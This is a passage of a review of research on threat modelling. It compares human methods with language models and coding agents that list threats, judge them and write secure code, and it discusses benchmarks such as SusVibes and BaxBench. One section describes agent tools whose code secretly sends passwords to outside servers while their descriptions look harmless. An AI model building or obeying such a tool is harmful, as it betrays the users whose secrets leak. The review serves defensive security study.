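At both firms, the eSTRIDE team found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team. The count of 15 wrong threats at the truck maker overstates the errors, because 13 of them had too little detail to assess.

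Tuma and colleagues give no figure for recall, but comparing the two teams at each firm gives an upper bound. At the driving firm, the STRIDE team found 6 high-priority threats and the eSTRIDE team found 15. Four of these were the same, so together the teams found 17 different threats. Recall was therefore at most 35% (6 of 17) for the STRIDE team and 88% (15 of 17) for the eSTRIDE team. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found all eight of the high-priority threats that either team identified, while the STRIDE team found only four, despite the firm's security expertise. True recall may well be lower in every case, because there could be threats that neither team found.

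This is better evidence about severe threats than the student experiments offer, but it is still limited. Each firm had only one team per method, so the difference could be due to the people on the teams rather than the methods. Some of the researchers had also designed eSTRIDE, and one of them did most of the scoring, though they checked unclear cases with experts at the firms.

Expertise seemed to affect which threats people named more than how many they named. The novices found about twice as many correct threats per hour, but only 29% were high-priority, compared with 48% at the truck maker. The novices' threats clustered in tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while the more experienced teams covered the categories more evenly. The firms analysed different systems, which may explain some of these differences. All four teams found between about 0.6 and 1.9 correct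 threats per person-hour, close to the range for the students with the publishing system.

The novices found it harder to rank the threats. The STRIDE team at the truck maker gave 73% of its threats the same priority as the researchers, and its usual mistake was to rate a severe threat as medium. The STRIDE team at the driving firm agreed with the researchers on only 32%, and the researchers lowered half of its ratings. Overrating a threat wastes effort, but underrating one is more dangerous because a team short of time may never fix a threat marked medium.

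### Threat modelling at work

Outside experiments, people follow the procedures more loosely. The Dutch practitioners whom Verreydt and colleagues interviewed, who all had dedicated security roles, mostly used STRIDE to prompt discussion, and not necessarily with its mapping table. They usually had no strict rule for when to stop, and sessions ended when nobody raised new threats or the group had covered every element. The student teams' results suggest that running out of ideas doesn't reliably show that an analysis is complete.

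The interviewees agreed that teams should repeat the exercise as their software changes, but most did it only once. Some security teams were still working through a backlog of high-risk applications already in use, when design flaws are harder to fix. Incident responders, who know which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, rarely had time to attend.

One interviewee thought that developers who had seen threat modelling done could do it themselves, except for a "last 5%" that security experts notice. Nobody had measured this, and the student results make it look optimistic. Another interviewee had found that teams given worked examples tended to repeat the threats in them and overlook others.

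Many interviewees valued the exercise more than the resulting document because it teaches developers to think about security. That makes sense for a team that will also build the next application. An agent that starts each session afresh learns little from the exercise, so nearly all the benefit has to come from the list of threats and the changes it leads to.

Other organisations may practise threat modelling less well than these interviews suggest. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre supplied the contacts, most interviewees advocated threat modelling, and none of the organisations had tried it and given up.

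### Comparing predictions with later attacks

Few studies check whether the threats people predict match what later happens. One practitioner in the Dutch study called the value of threat modelling "an article of faith", although others described individual successes, such as an analysis during procurement that later prevented a ransomware attack.

For *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. In the method they taught, called Center of Gravity, the analyst identifies the one asset an objective most depends on, works out what that asset needs to function, and asks what could take each of those things away. The participants were taught for an hour, then spent an hour applying the method to their own jobs. Together they proposed 147 different defences,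 64% of which the organisation did not already have in place.

Stevens and colleagues then followed the organisation's logs for 120 days. Defences the participants had designed blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts, and led to repairs for three previously unknown vulnerabilities in public web servers. So at least some of the predicted threats were real, and acting on them was useful. But the results count only successes. Estimating recall would also require a list of attacks and flaws the participants failed to predict. The study also had no comparison group, so other defences might have stopped some of the same attacks.

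An interviewee in Verreydt and colleagues' study suggested checking, after a penetration test, which of the flaws it found were missing from the threat model. Most organisations could do this, and it would score analysts against problems that testers actually found in the system. The score could still overstate the analysts' performance, because some testers start from the threat model and so may look mainly where the analysts have already looked.

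## How well models list threats for systems described to them

A recent model can name most of a system's known flaws when given a good description of the system. The best result so far comes from *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026), in which a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5 covered 58 of the 63 known flaws in a practice banking application. In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, student teams found about a third of the threats to a different system. There is much less evidence on how many of the threats that models name are real.

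Studies of this subject mix three tasks: sorting threats, judging them and listing them. In sorting, an evaluator tells a model that a patient at the clinic can read somebody else's letter by changing a number, and asks which STRIDE category this falls under. In judging, the evaluator asks whether the threat is real in this application. In listing, the evaluator supplies only a description of the application and asks what could go wrong. Only listing requires the model to anticipate harm, because in the other two tasks someone else has already thought of the threat.

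The models in these studies range from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models have surpassed all of them. Low scores from the older models are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Sorting and judging threats that someone else has named

In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the names of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. The highest accuracy was 72%, where accuracy counted both the categories a model rightly included and those it rightly left out.

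Some of the errors look like disagreements with the reference answers. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that phones contact when they join. Every model called this spoofing, but the reference answer was information disclosure alone, because AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy classified the threat from the viewpoint of the phone user whose details leak. Spoofing seems a reasonable answer, and they accept that their classification may not be the only correct one.

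More worryingly, they found that the models nearly always classed eavesdropping as information disclosure only, although an eavesdropper may use what they hear to impersonate someone or alter data. An agent that stops at the first consequence like this might note that a stolen clinic password exposes letters but miss that the thief could also delete them.

In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) repeated the exercise with eight open models in 52 configurations. Extra training on telecommunications or security texts didn't consistently help. The larger models generally did better, but not well enough to rely on. All eight were small by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

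Sorting also matters less in practice than the other two tasks, because a developer who learns about letter 1042 can add the ownership check without knowing the threat's category.

Judging threats is more useful than listing them, because an agent with a long list has to discard the threats that don't apply. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis* (2024) describes a test at an Italian security company in which seven experts and a model with extra training on the task classified the same 40 samples. The model was faster than the experts and more accurate than six of them, according to *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), which reports the same case study. A general-purpose model did worse than the experts. Both models were given the samples, so the test doesn't show whether either would have thought of those risks itself.

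Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, ran a pilot in which 41 master's students judged whether threats to two common software tasks were real. Half the threats were real and half were bogus. Each student had a data flow diagram, access to GPT-3.5 for advice, both, or neither. Students with GPT-3.5 accepted more of both the real and the bogus threats, so its advice may have made them more willing to accept threats without making them better at telling the two kinds apart.

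Judging a threat can depend on a setting that a short description may not mention, as with the clinic's storage folder. In one of the bogus threats, an attacker without an account submits code to a project on GitHub. Mbaka and Tuma rule this out because GitHub's branch protection rules stop unwanted changes to a project's main code. But a project's owner has to set those rules up.

### Producing a list of security threats

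Early work on listing threats had no agreed benchmark for scoring the lists, as *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) noted. Its first trial gave GPT-3.5 a description of a simple application and requested a threat model, but the reply was a question about which framework to follow. *Auspex* (2025), which presents a tool that produces threat models for banking systems in minutes, relies on experts' opinions of their quality and usefulness. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) reports precision and recall above 0.70 for a small model with extra training, but these scores measure agreement with a NIST catalogue of security controls, so they probably reflect how well the model chooses defences as much as how well it foresees threats.

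A larger test followed in 2025. Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, assembled 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud platform, with a threat model for each by two security engineers. Six models read the code that sets up each system, in some runs together with code describing its diagram, and wrote their own threat models. Munshi and colleagues then checked how many of the experts' labels also appeared in each model's answer. GPT-4.1 did best when it had the diagram and three worked examples:

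| Source of the labels | Share of the experts' labels that GPT-4.1 also gave |
|---|---|
| STRIDE | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10, a list of critical risks in web applications | 90.0% |
| ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques | 49.9% |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw | 39.1% |

These figures measure recall of labels, not threats. STRIDE has only six categories, so a list with one weak threat in each would score 100%. An analysis of the clinic could get credit for information disclosure by mentioning unencrypted traffic, even if it left out letter 1042. The CWE score may instead be too low, because the catalogue has hundreds of entries, many closely related, and a model can describe the right flaw but give a neighbouring code.

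Munshi and colleagues don't report precision, so adding labels that the experts hadn't used didn't lower a model's score. They also checked which of Amazon's services each analysis named, and even GPT-4.1 named only 56% of those in the experts' threat models. A developer may struggle to act on a threat that is listed with no location or the wrong one.

Extra material improved the stronger models' results but worsened the weakest model's. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 57% of the STRIDE labels with only the set-up code, and 20% with the diagram and examples as well. Munshi and colleagues attribute the drop to more invented content. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

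*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) scored 56 threat models that six tools had written for two systems with biometric login against lists representing human novices and experts. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially on expert-level threats. The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model.

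That study matched threats using a program that compares the meanings of sentences. Such a program can miss a match when two accounts of the same threat are worded differently, so some of the low scores may be matching errors. Even so, the tools did worst on the threats that take expertise to see, so benchmarks made up mostly of textbook threats may overstate how well the tools find threats.

Adamov and colleagues checked threat lists against known flaws instead of human lists. They used two applications that security trainers had deliberately made vulnerable: AzureGoat, a cloud system with seven known flaws, and VulnBank, the banking application with 63. They gave their own GPT-5 tool an architecture diagram, a data flow diagram and a description of each application, and added project documents in some VulnBank runs. For comparison, they gave the same diagrams to Microsoft's Threat Modeling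 Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one listed threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

| | AzureGoat (7 flaws) | VulnBank (63 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 (57%) | 35 (56%) |
| GPT-5 tool, no extra documents | 7 (100%) | 46 (73%) |
| GPT-5 tool, some extra documents | not run | 54 (86%) |
| GPT-5 tool, more extra documents | not run | 52 (83%) |
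| The two runs with documents, combined | not run | 58 (92%) |

One of the AzureGoat flaws is an insecure direct object reference, the same type of flaw as the clinic's missing ownership check. The GPT-5 tool listed it from the description alone, while Microsoft's tool missed it.

The VulnBank figures also suggest that one list isn't enough. The model found 48 flaws in both runs with documents, another six in only one of them, and another four in only the other. Someone reading just one list couldn't have known that the same model could name several more.

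The 92% figure may overstate GPT-5's ability, for several reasons. Training applications contain well-known kinds of flaw, so a general list of threats can cover many of them. Microsoft's tool covered more than half with no real understanding of the application. GPT-5's training data may also have included material about these two applications. Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise a familiar design. They also developed the tool they were testing. However, newer kinds of threat explain only part of that tool's lead over Microsoft's. Ten of the VulnBank flaws concern an AI customer support feature, and Microsoft's tool missed them all. Without those ten, the combined GPT-5 runs covered 48 of 53 flaws (91%) and Microsoft's tool 35 of 53 (66%).

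The largest gap is that nobody scored false alarms, so a tool that listed every threat it could generate would score 100% on this measure. Adamov and colleagues argue that a plausible STRIDE threat is valid even if the application turns out not to have the matching flaw, because a system can face any number of valid threats. This is fair for a design that hasn't been built, since the builder needs to defend against all of them. It is less help to someone at the clinic who has a finished application, a long list of threats and half an hour to spend on each.

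### What the description leaves out

A model can't name a threat that depends on a detail missing from the system's description. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, studied this problem in AI agents, which choose their tools by reading short descriptions of them. In their opening example, a tool provides a weather forecast as described, but its code also reads a file of passwords and sends the contents to an outside server. An analyst who had only the description would find nothing wrong with the tool. The paper cites earlier studies in which 10% to 13% of tool descriptions didn't match the tools' code.

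Santra and colleagues criticise STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write threat models, for never reading the code. This criticism may be out of date, because the tool's page now lists code repository analysis as a feature.

Reading the code helps models identify leaks, but they still get some details wrong. Santra and colleagues made 14 altered versions of ten real agents, hiding one or two leaks in each and leaving the tools' descriptions unchanged. Models read the code and reported seven facts about each leak, including which secret escaped, where it left the program, and which functions it passed through. The score was the average over the seven facts, with one point for a correct fact and half a point for a partly correct one. With the best of three prompting strategies for each agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.903 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.888. ACaM, which combines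 a model with static analysis (software that traces data through code without running it), averaged 0.980.

Most of that difference came from errors in tracing a leak's route. The models usually identified the secret and where it left the system, but 40% of the time they failed to give the full sequence of functions connecting the two, compared with 7% for ACaM. The route matters because two tools can leak a secret together even when neither looks dangerous alone. For example, one of an agent's tools might fetch the news and leave its access key in memory that both tools share. If the other tool backs up the user's preferences by uploading everything in that memory, it sends the key to a company that should never have it.

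The models also tended to stop at the first route they found to a dangerous point. In one of the unaltered agents, five inputs led to the same unprotected Python interpreter, where an attacker could run any code. A developer who knew of only one route and blocked it would have left the other four open.

These scores measure finding flaws, which is easier than foreseeing them. The code already existed, and the models knew from the form with seven blanks that there was a leak. They would probably have done worse if they had had to think of the leak themselves.

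### Hazards without an attacker

There is less evidence on safety analysis, and it is less encouraging. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models a diagram of the pipes and instruments in an industrial process and asked each for a complete HAZOP worksheet. They then compared the results with a worksheet prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert version, on a measure that combines precision and recall, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid.

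Worksheets of this kind repeat a small set of words, such as "valve", "pump" and "pressure", which may explain how both results can be true. A scenario in which the wrong valve causes the wrong problem still uses most of the expected words. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At the rates Lee and colleagues found, only about 7 to 13 of those would be valid, and an engineer would have to work out which ones.

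The models' proposed safeguards leaned heavily towards procedures. For the clinic's lost referral, a procedural safeguard would be telling staff to phone any patient whose letter seems to be missing. Changing the upload form so that it rejects files the staff page can't display would be more dependable, because it works even when the staff are busy. An agent is well placed to make technical changes like this, so a bias towards procedures would waste its main advantage. The models in this study included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, so current models may not do as badly.

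Some of the weakness comes from asking the model for everything at once. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes an engineer-led workflow that breaks the task into steps. The model first expands a short account of the system into a fuller description and a set of requirements, which an engineer reviews. It then proposes hazards, using relevant safety documents that the software retrieves. On a small case in which people and machines share manufacturing work, the workflow produced a better set of hazards than an ordinary model and took less expert effort than a workshop. Its results were still less complete than those of experts working alone, though the account gives no figures to show by how much.

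Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, went further and gave part of STPA to ordinary software. In their tool, a model proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and control actions. The software then creates a blank entry for each of the four ways each action could be unsafe, and the model must fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. If the clinic analysis includes the nurse who books appointments, the model can't skip the case in which the nurse fails to book one. But the model chooses which controllers to list, and if it leaves out the nurse, the software creates no entries for the nurse's actions.

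Using this structure for a car's emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183. These counts don't show how many entries were valid or important.

Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse its own design. They had already used STPA to derive 29 principles for AI safety-analysis tools. Of these, 21 "tool principles" concern the content of an analysis, such as not inventing safety standards. The other eight are governance principles about the surrounding software, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. They tested how many of the principles came up when a pair of models analysed the tool:

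| Pair of models | Tool principles (of 21) | Governance principles (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 3 |

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that model ability is the limiting factor. The stronger pair of models did better, but the prompt contained all 29 principles, so the models were applying a list they had been given. When the weaker pair ran without the principles, its analysis matched six of the eight governance principles, twice as many as with the full list. Over three repeats, it matched an average of 4.7 without the list and 3.0 with it. A fairer test of foresight would compare the two pairs without the list.

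The scoring is another reason for doubt. A principle counted as recovered if the analysis contained certain key phrases. When a language model judged the same question, it agreed only weakly with the phrase search (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The models did more than copy the prompt, though. Given the same principles, they raised almost none of the governance principles for the braking system, where those are mostly irrelevant. The stronger pair also raised all eight for a second AI tool, a code review assistant whose description mentioned neither logs nor hidden malicious instructions. So these models could tell where a supplied principle applied, which is useful for an agent with a checklist but falls short of thinking of the principle unaided. People also designed the tool and wrote its description, so the models weren't foreseeing flaws in something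 they had built.

### Other common errors

Many model-written threats are too generic to act on. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, gives examples for a face recognition login. A good one described an attacker holding up a photograph or video of the real user. A poor one warned that attackers might repeatedly try different feature vectors (the numbers the system computes from a face) and recommended the usual limits on login attempts. In another case, STRIDE-GPT listed a defence, "log all successful and failed authentication attempts", as a threat. Verreydt and colleagues suggest that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a fix, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. Lenient scoring can hide the problem, because a generic threat may still count as covering a real flaw.

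Models also invent facts. Some of the small models that Pourhanifeh and colleagues tested invented STRIDE categories, or gave a label and then an explanation that contradicted it. In hazard analysis, a model may cite a safety standard that doesn't apply or doesn't exist. Specific instructions seem to reduce such errors. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke invented citations, overconfidence, skipped steps and similar faults. Adding the 21 tool principles to the prompt raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

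Models also often rank threats poorly. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* examines the model's answer about a small sample of web application code. The model called four issues high-priority and then added a fifth "major" one, which gives a developer little idea of where to start. Its list of assets at risk mixed things worth protecting, such as the user database, with ways of attacking them. Shostack, who sells training in threat modelling, considers the answer a bad threat model that is just credible enough to convince a non-expert. STRIDE-GPT can attach DREAD scores to its threats, but Shostack objects to that scheme, so the resulting order may be no more trustworthy.

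## Naming the likely flaws before writing the code

Asking an agent to name the likely flaws before it starts coding makes its code only slightly safer. In the most direct test so far, an agent picked the right type of flaw for more than half of its tasks, but 71% of its working solutions were still insecure. Telling the agent the right type of flaw in advance helped about as little. Fuller security requirements and lessons from an agent's own past failures seem to help more, though the good results come mostly from small programs.

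An agent that lists the likely flaws in code it is about to write can act on the list, unlike a model that lists threats to someone else's system. The experiments below therefore measure both how good the agent's predictions are and what it does with them.

### How SusVibes turns old fixes into tests

SusVibes is a benchmark of 186 feature requests for open-source Python projects. In every case, a developer once built the feature with a security flaw and someone later fixed it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, started with about 20,000 records of such fixes and built each task in four steps:

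1. They took the version of the project from just before the fix, which still had the flaw.
2. An agent deleted the code for the whole feature from that version.
3. Another agent wrote a feature request based on the deleted code, with instructions not to mention security.
4. A third agent checked that everything in the fixed version followed reasonably from the request. If something did not, the process returned to step 2 and deleted more code.

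Each task has functional tests, which check that the feature works, and security tests, which check for that one flaw and mostly come from the developers' own fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. Five engineers then revised any security tests that might have rejected a different but equally safe solution.

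If the clinic's letter page were a SusVibes task, the request would be for a page where patients can open their letters. A functional test would check that a patient can open their own letter, and a security test would check that they can't open somebody else's.

The real flaws are often less obvious than that. One task, from the website framework Django, is to write the function that checks a password at login. If an account has no usable password, the secure version still runs a dummy check, so that the reply takes about as long as usual. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately. It worked, but an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist. In another task, Gemini 2.5 Pro rebuilt a web library's login sessions. Its code stored each session's creation time and maximum age but never compared them, so sessions never expired.

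A low score on SusVibes doesn't show that agents are worse than people. Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had implemented insecurely, so the original developers would have scored zero on security. An agent that passes has avoided one known flaw, but it may have added others that the tests don't cover.

### Letting the agent pick the flaw types

Zhao and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, in the SWE-agent harness with three sets of instructions. All three included a general reminder to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, and one added nothing to it. In the "self-selection" runs, the agent also received a list of the 79 flaw types that occur in SusVibes, with descriptions from the CWE catalogue. It had to choose the types most closely related to the task, save them in a file, and keep them in mind while coding. In the "oracle" runs, the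 instructions gave the agent the task's true flaw type.

| Instructions | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) | 21% |
| Agent picks the types | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) | 29% |
| Agent receives the true type | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) | 27% |

When the agent first picked the likely flaw types, it produced five more secure solutions and 13 fewer working ones. The scores reflect one attempt per task, and Deng and colleagues found that identical runs often differ, so a gain of five tasks could easily be chance. Results changed on many individual tasks, with some insecure solutions becoming secure and some that had been both working and secure no longer working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent focused on security and overlooked other requirements.

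The agent picked 7.2 types per task on average, while the benchmark's labels give only 1.08 true types per task. Zhao and colleagues scored the picks separately for three groups of solutions:

| | Not working | Working but insecure | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

An agent that picked 7.2 of the 79 types at random would have a recall of about 0.09 (7.2 / 79), so this agent did at least six times better than chance. Chance is a weak baseline, though, because some types of flaw are far more common than others. If the seven most common types made up half of the labels, an agent could reach a recall of 0.5 by naming those seven every time, without reading the task. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a fixed list like this, so it is unclear how much of the recall came from understanding the task.

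The agent also had help it wouldn't normally have, because its list left out every type in the catalogue that doesn't occur in SusVibes.

On the other hand, the scoring may have been too strict about near misses, as with the CWE labels in Munshi and colleagues' benchmark. The clinic's missing ownership check belongs under CWE-639, so an agent that chose the broader CWE-863, "incorrect authorization", would have foreseen the flaw but received no credit.

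The low precision matters less than it seems to. With 1.08 true types and 7.2 picks per task, even an agent that always included the true types would have a precision of only 0.15 (1.08 / 7.2). Some of the "wrong" picks may also have been real risks that nobody had reported, so precision is a poor measure of how many false alarms the agent raised.

### Why the right type wasn't enough

When the agent wrote a flaw, it had often picked the right type beforehand. The self-selection runs produced 66 working but insecure solutions, and a recall of 0.56 means the agent had picked the right type for about 37 of them. Picking the right type is well short of fully foreseeing the harm, since a type doesn't specify where in the code the problem will arise. But it suggests that many failures came after the agent had noticed the general kind of danger.

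Zhao and colleagues point out that recall was higher for the secure solutions (0.67 versus 0.56), and conclude that correct picks help an agent write secure code. The evidence is thin, because there were only 27 secure solutions and the difference in recall amounts to about three of them.

The oracle runs are more informative because the agent was given the true flaw type every time and didn't have to pick one. Even so, 75 of its 103 working solutions were insecure, so failing to think of the right type can't have been the only obstacle. The agent may have been unable to build the defence, or the type may have been too general to be useful. In a case like the Django login, the label "observable timing discrepancy" helps little until the agent works out that an account without a password produces a faster reply.

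### Newer agents on the same tasks

Scores have risen considerably since Claude 4 Sonnet. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* ranks newer agents on a slightly different version of SusVibes. The instructions tell the agents to follow security best practices but don't ask them to pick flaw types. In September 2026, Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% on the functional tests and 37.4% on both sets, not counting fixes it appeared to have memorised. Results for other agents come from the leaderboard and from Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*:

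| Harness and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

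The best agent produces solutions that both work and are secure at nearly five times Claude 4 Sonnet's rate, so the self-selection results may be a poor guide to current models. But more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still had the flaw.

The top three agents also had about the same secure share. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5 because more of its code worked, not because its working code was safer. Haynes takes the similar results from two companies' models as a sign that the problem itself is hard. That may be right, but Fable 5.1 had only 156 working solutions, so its share could be off by about eight points by chance.

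Some of the secure solutions do show an agent foreseeing harm. One task asked for a page that displays the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original developers had served the log as an ordinary file, so anyone on the network could read it without logging in. Before writing any code, Fable 5.1 looked at how the program serves files and concluded that "static paths bypass the view auth check", meaning that files served this way don't require a login. It then built a page that did require a login. The clinic's agent would need to reason in much the same way to notice that strangers could download letters from the storage folder.

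Scores depend on the harness as well as the model. Compagna (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5, take two* that Fable 5.0 reached 72.6% and 29% in the Cursor harness, well above its results in Claude Code. Endor Labs also sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits when agents look insecure, although this is less likely to bias how it ranks them against each other.

SusVibes covers only Python. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) introduces a benchmark of 105 tasks in C and C++. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent tested on C and C++ tasks wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of them.

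### Giving the agent security requirements

An agent may write safer code if its instructions state what the code must do to be safe. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 built six web applications twice each. The two requests were identical except that one ended with a list of security requirements, such as checking whether each user may access each resource, storing passwords only in scrambled form, and keeping secret keys out of the code. The list was the same for all six applications, so it did not show which requirements mattered most for each.

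Andročec used scanning tools and manual tests to confirm 51 security problems in the plain versions and 24 in the versions with requirements. All 13 problems rated critical or high were in the plain versions. In the worst case, the code contained the secret key that protects login tokens, so an attacker could log in as any user. Three of the plain applications stored passwords as ordinary text. The model avoided this when the requirements mentioned it, so it could store passwords more safely but didn't do so unprompted.

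These results look much better than those from SusVibes, but the study is small. Andročec generated each version only once, and also wrote the requests and rated the problems. The applications had no shared set of functional tests, so the requirements may have broken some features without anyone noticing. The flaws were also of common kinds, which a general list is likely to cover, and the applications were new, whereas SusVibes projects average 236,000 lines of existing code.

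*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) separates two reasons why a model might write insecure code. In a capability failure, the model can't build the protection, while in a specification failure it could but doesn't work out that the task needs it. Giving the model the requirements should fix only specification failures.

Farinha tested this with software that matches terms in a task to a catalogue of security requirements and gives the relevant ones to the agent. On 59 small Python tasks from a benchmark called DualGauge, the share that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both sets of tests rose from 12 to 18, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

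On 28 larger tasks from BaxBench, which checks the server side of web applications with functional tests and real attacks, the results were less clear:

| Instructions | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the catalogue | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Warning about the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The catalogue raised the share of working applications that were secure as much as a warning about the exact weaknesses being tested did. But it led to only one more working and secure application, because fewer applications worked. Several failed because they were stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a password with five.

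Farinha partly blames the functional tests, since a minimum password length is sensible. That seems fair for this example. But when the model was warned about the tested weaknesses, 27 applications worked and 23 of those were secure, so it could write safe code that passed the tests if it knew which dangers mattered. A long list of requirements may leave the agent to guess how strictly to apply each one. Farinha also wrote the catalogue, and other people's requirements might work better or worse.

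A separate agent can also turn general advice into instructions for a particular task. In *MACGEN*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a "security advisor" that names the likely CWE types, looks up published guidance on them, and writes instructions for the agent that produces the code. They tested it with GPT-4o on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short coding tasks. On its own, the advisor raised the share of solutions that were both correct and secure from 50.4% to 66.4%, but the share that were correct, secure or not, fell from 80.7% to 74.0%. Adding a planning agent and a reviewing agent raised these shares to 70.6% and 79.8%.

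The advisor also sees a draft of the code, so not all of this is foresight. When Yu and colleagues removed the part that inspects the draft, the share of correct and secure solutions fell from 70.6% for the full system to 56.3%. Removing the published guidance lowered it only to 62.2%. So with GPT-4o, finding flaws in a draft seems to have contributed more than looking up guidance in advance.

The full system also raised the share of correct and secure solutions on BaxBench from 42.4% to 61.2% with Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model. Most of that gain came from more applications working. Among working applications, the share that were secure rose only from about 73% to 77%.

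### Training a model to think of flaws unprompted

Someone has to supply requirements, so a model that thinks of likely flaws by itself would be more useful. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a request for a function that welcomes a user by name on a web page. The model QwQ 32B inserted the name directly into the page, so an attacker could enter a name containing code that runs in the browser. When asked for secure code, the model discussed security but only removed spaces from the name, which doesn't prevent the attack.

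Wang and colleagues collected 1,327 ordinary programming tasks with some security risk. They had DeepSeek R1 list the CWE types that might apply to each task, write a draft, and revise it to prevent those flaws. They then trained QwQ 32B and three other models on the tasks and DeepSeek R1's reasoning but left out the security instructions, so the models learned to consider possible flaws even when a request doesn't mention security.

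After training, QwQ 32B's share of correct and secure solutions rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval and from about 18% to 22.0% on BaxBench. Training on one group of flaws also helped with others, so the models probably learned more than a set of standard fixes.

The model's written reasoning also mentioned the true type of flaw 37 to 48 percentage points more often. A model could raise this figure just by mentioning more types, so the higher share of secure code is better evidence that the training helped. All the trained models are small and old by current standards. The modest gain on BaxBench suggests the method helps less with complete applications.

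### Learning from past failures

An agent could also improve by remembering its own mistakes, but current agents do this poorly. Guo and colleagues set up 14 sequences of tasks in which an agent wrote a flaw, saw the failing security tests, and tried to fix its code. They used three harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code), all running the open model Qwen3.6. The agents fixed the flaw in 85.7% of cases, but in a new session they wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, almost as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (27.5%).

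Guo and colleagues then gave agents guidance of increasing detail instead of an earlier failure. The clinic versions below are illustrations:

| Guidance | What it could be for the clinic | Runs with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5% |
| Short reminder | Follow security best practices | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles from a published guide | A long general checklist | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | Restrict access to protected data | 23.3% |
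| Principle rewritten for a class of code | If a request contains a record's number, check that the user may see that record | 16.7% |
| Guidance for the exact task | Let patients open only letters that belong to them | 6.9% |

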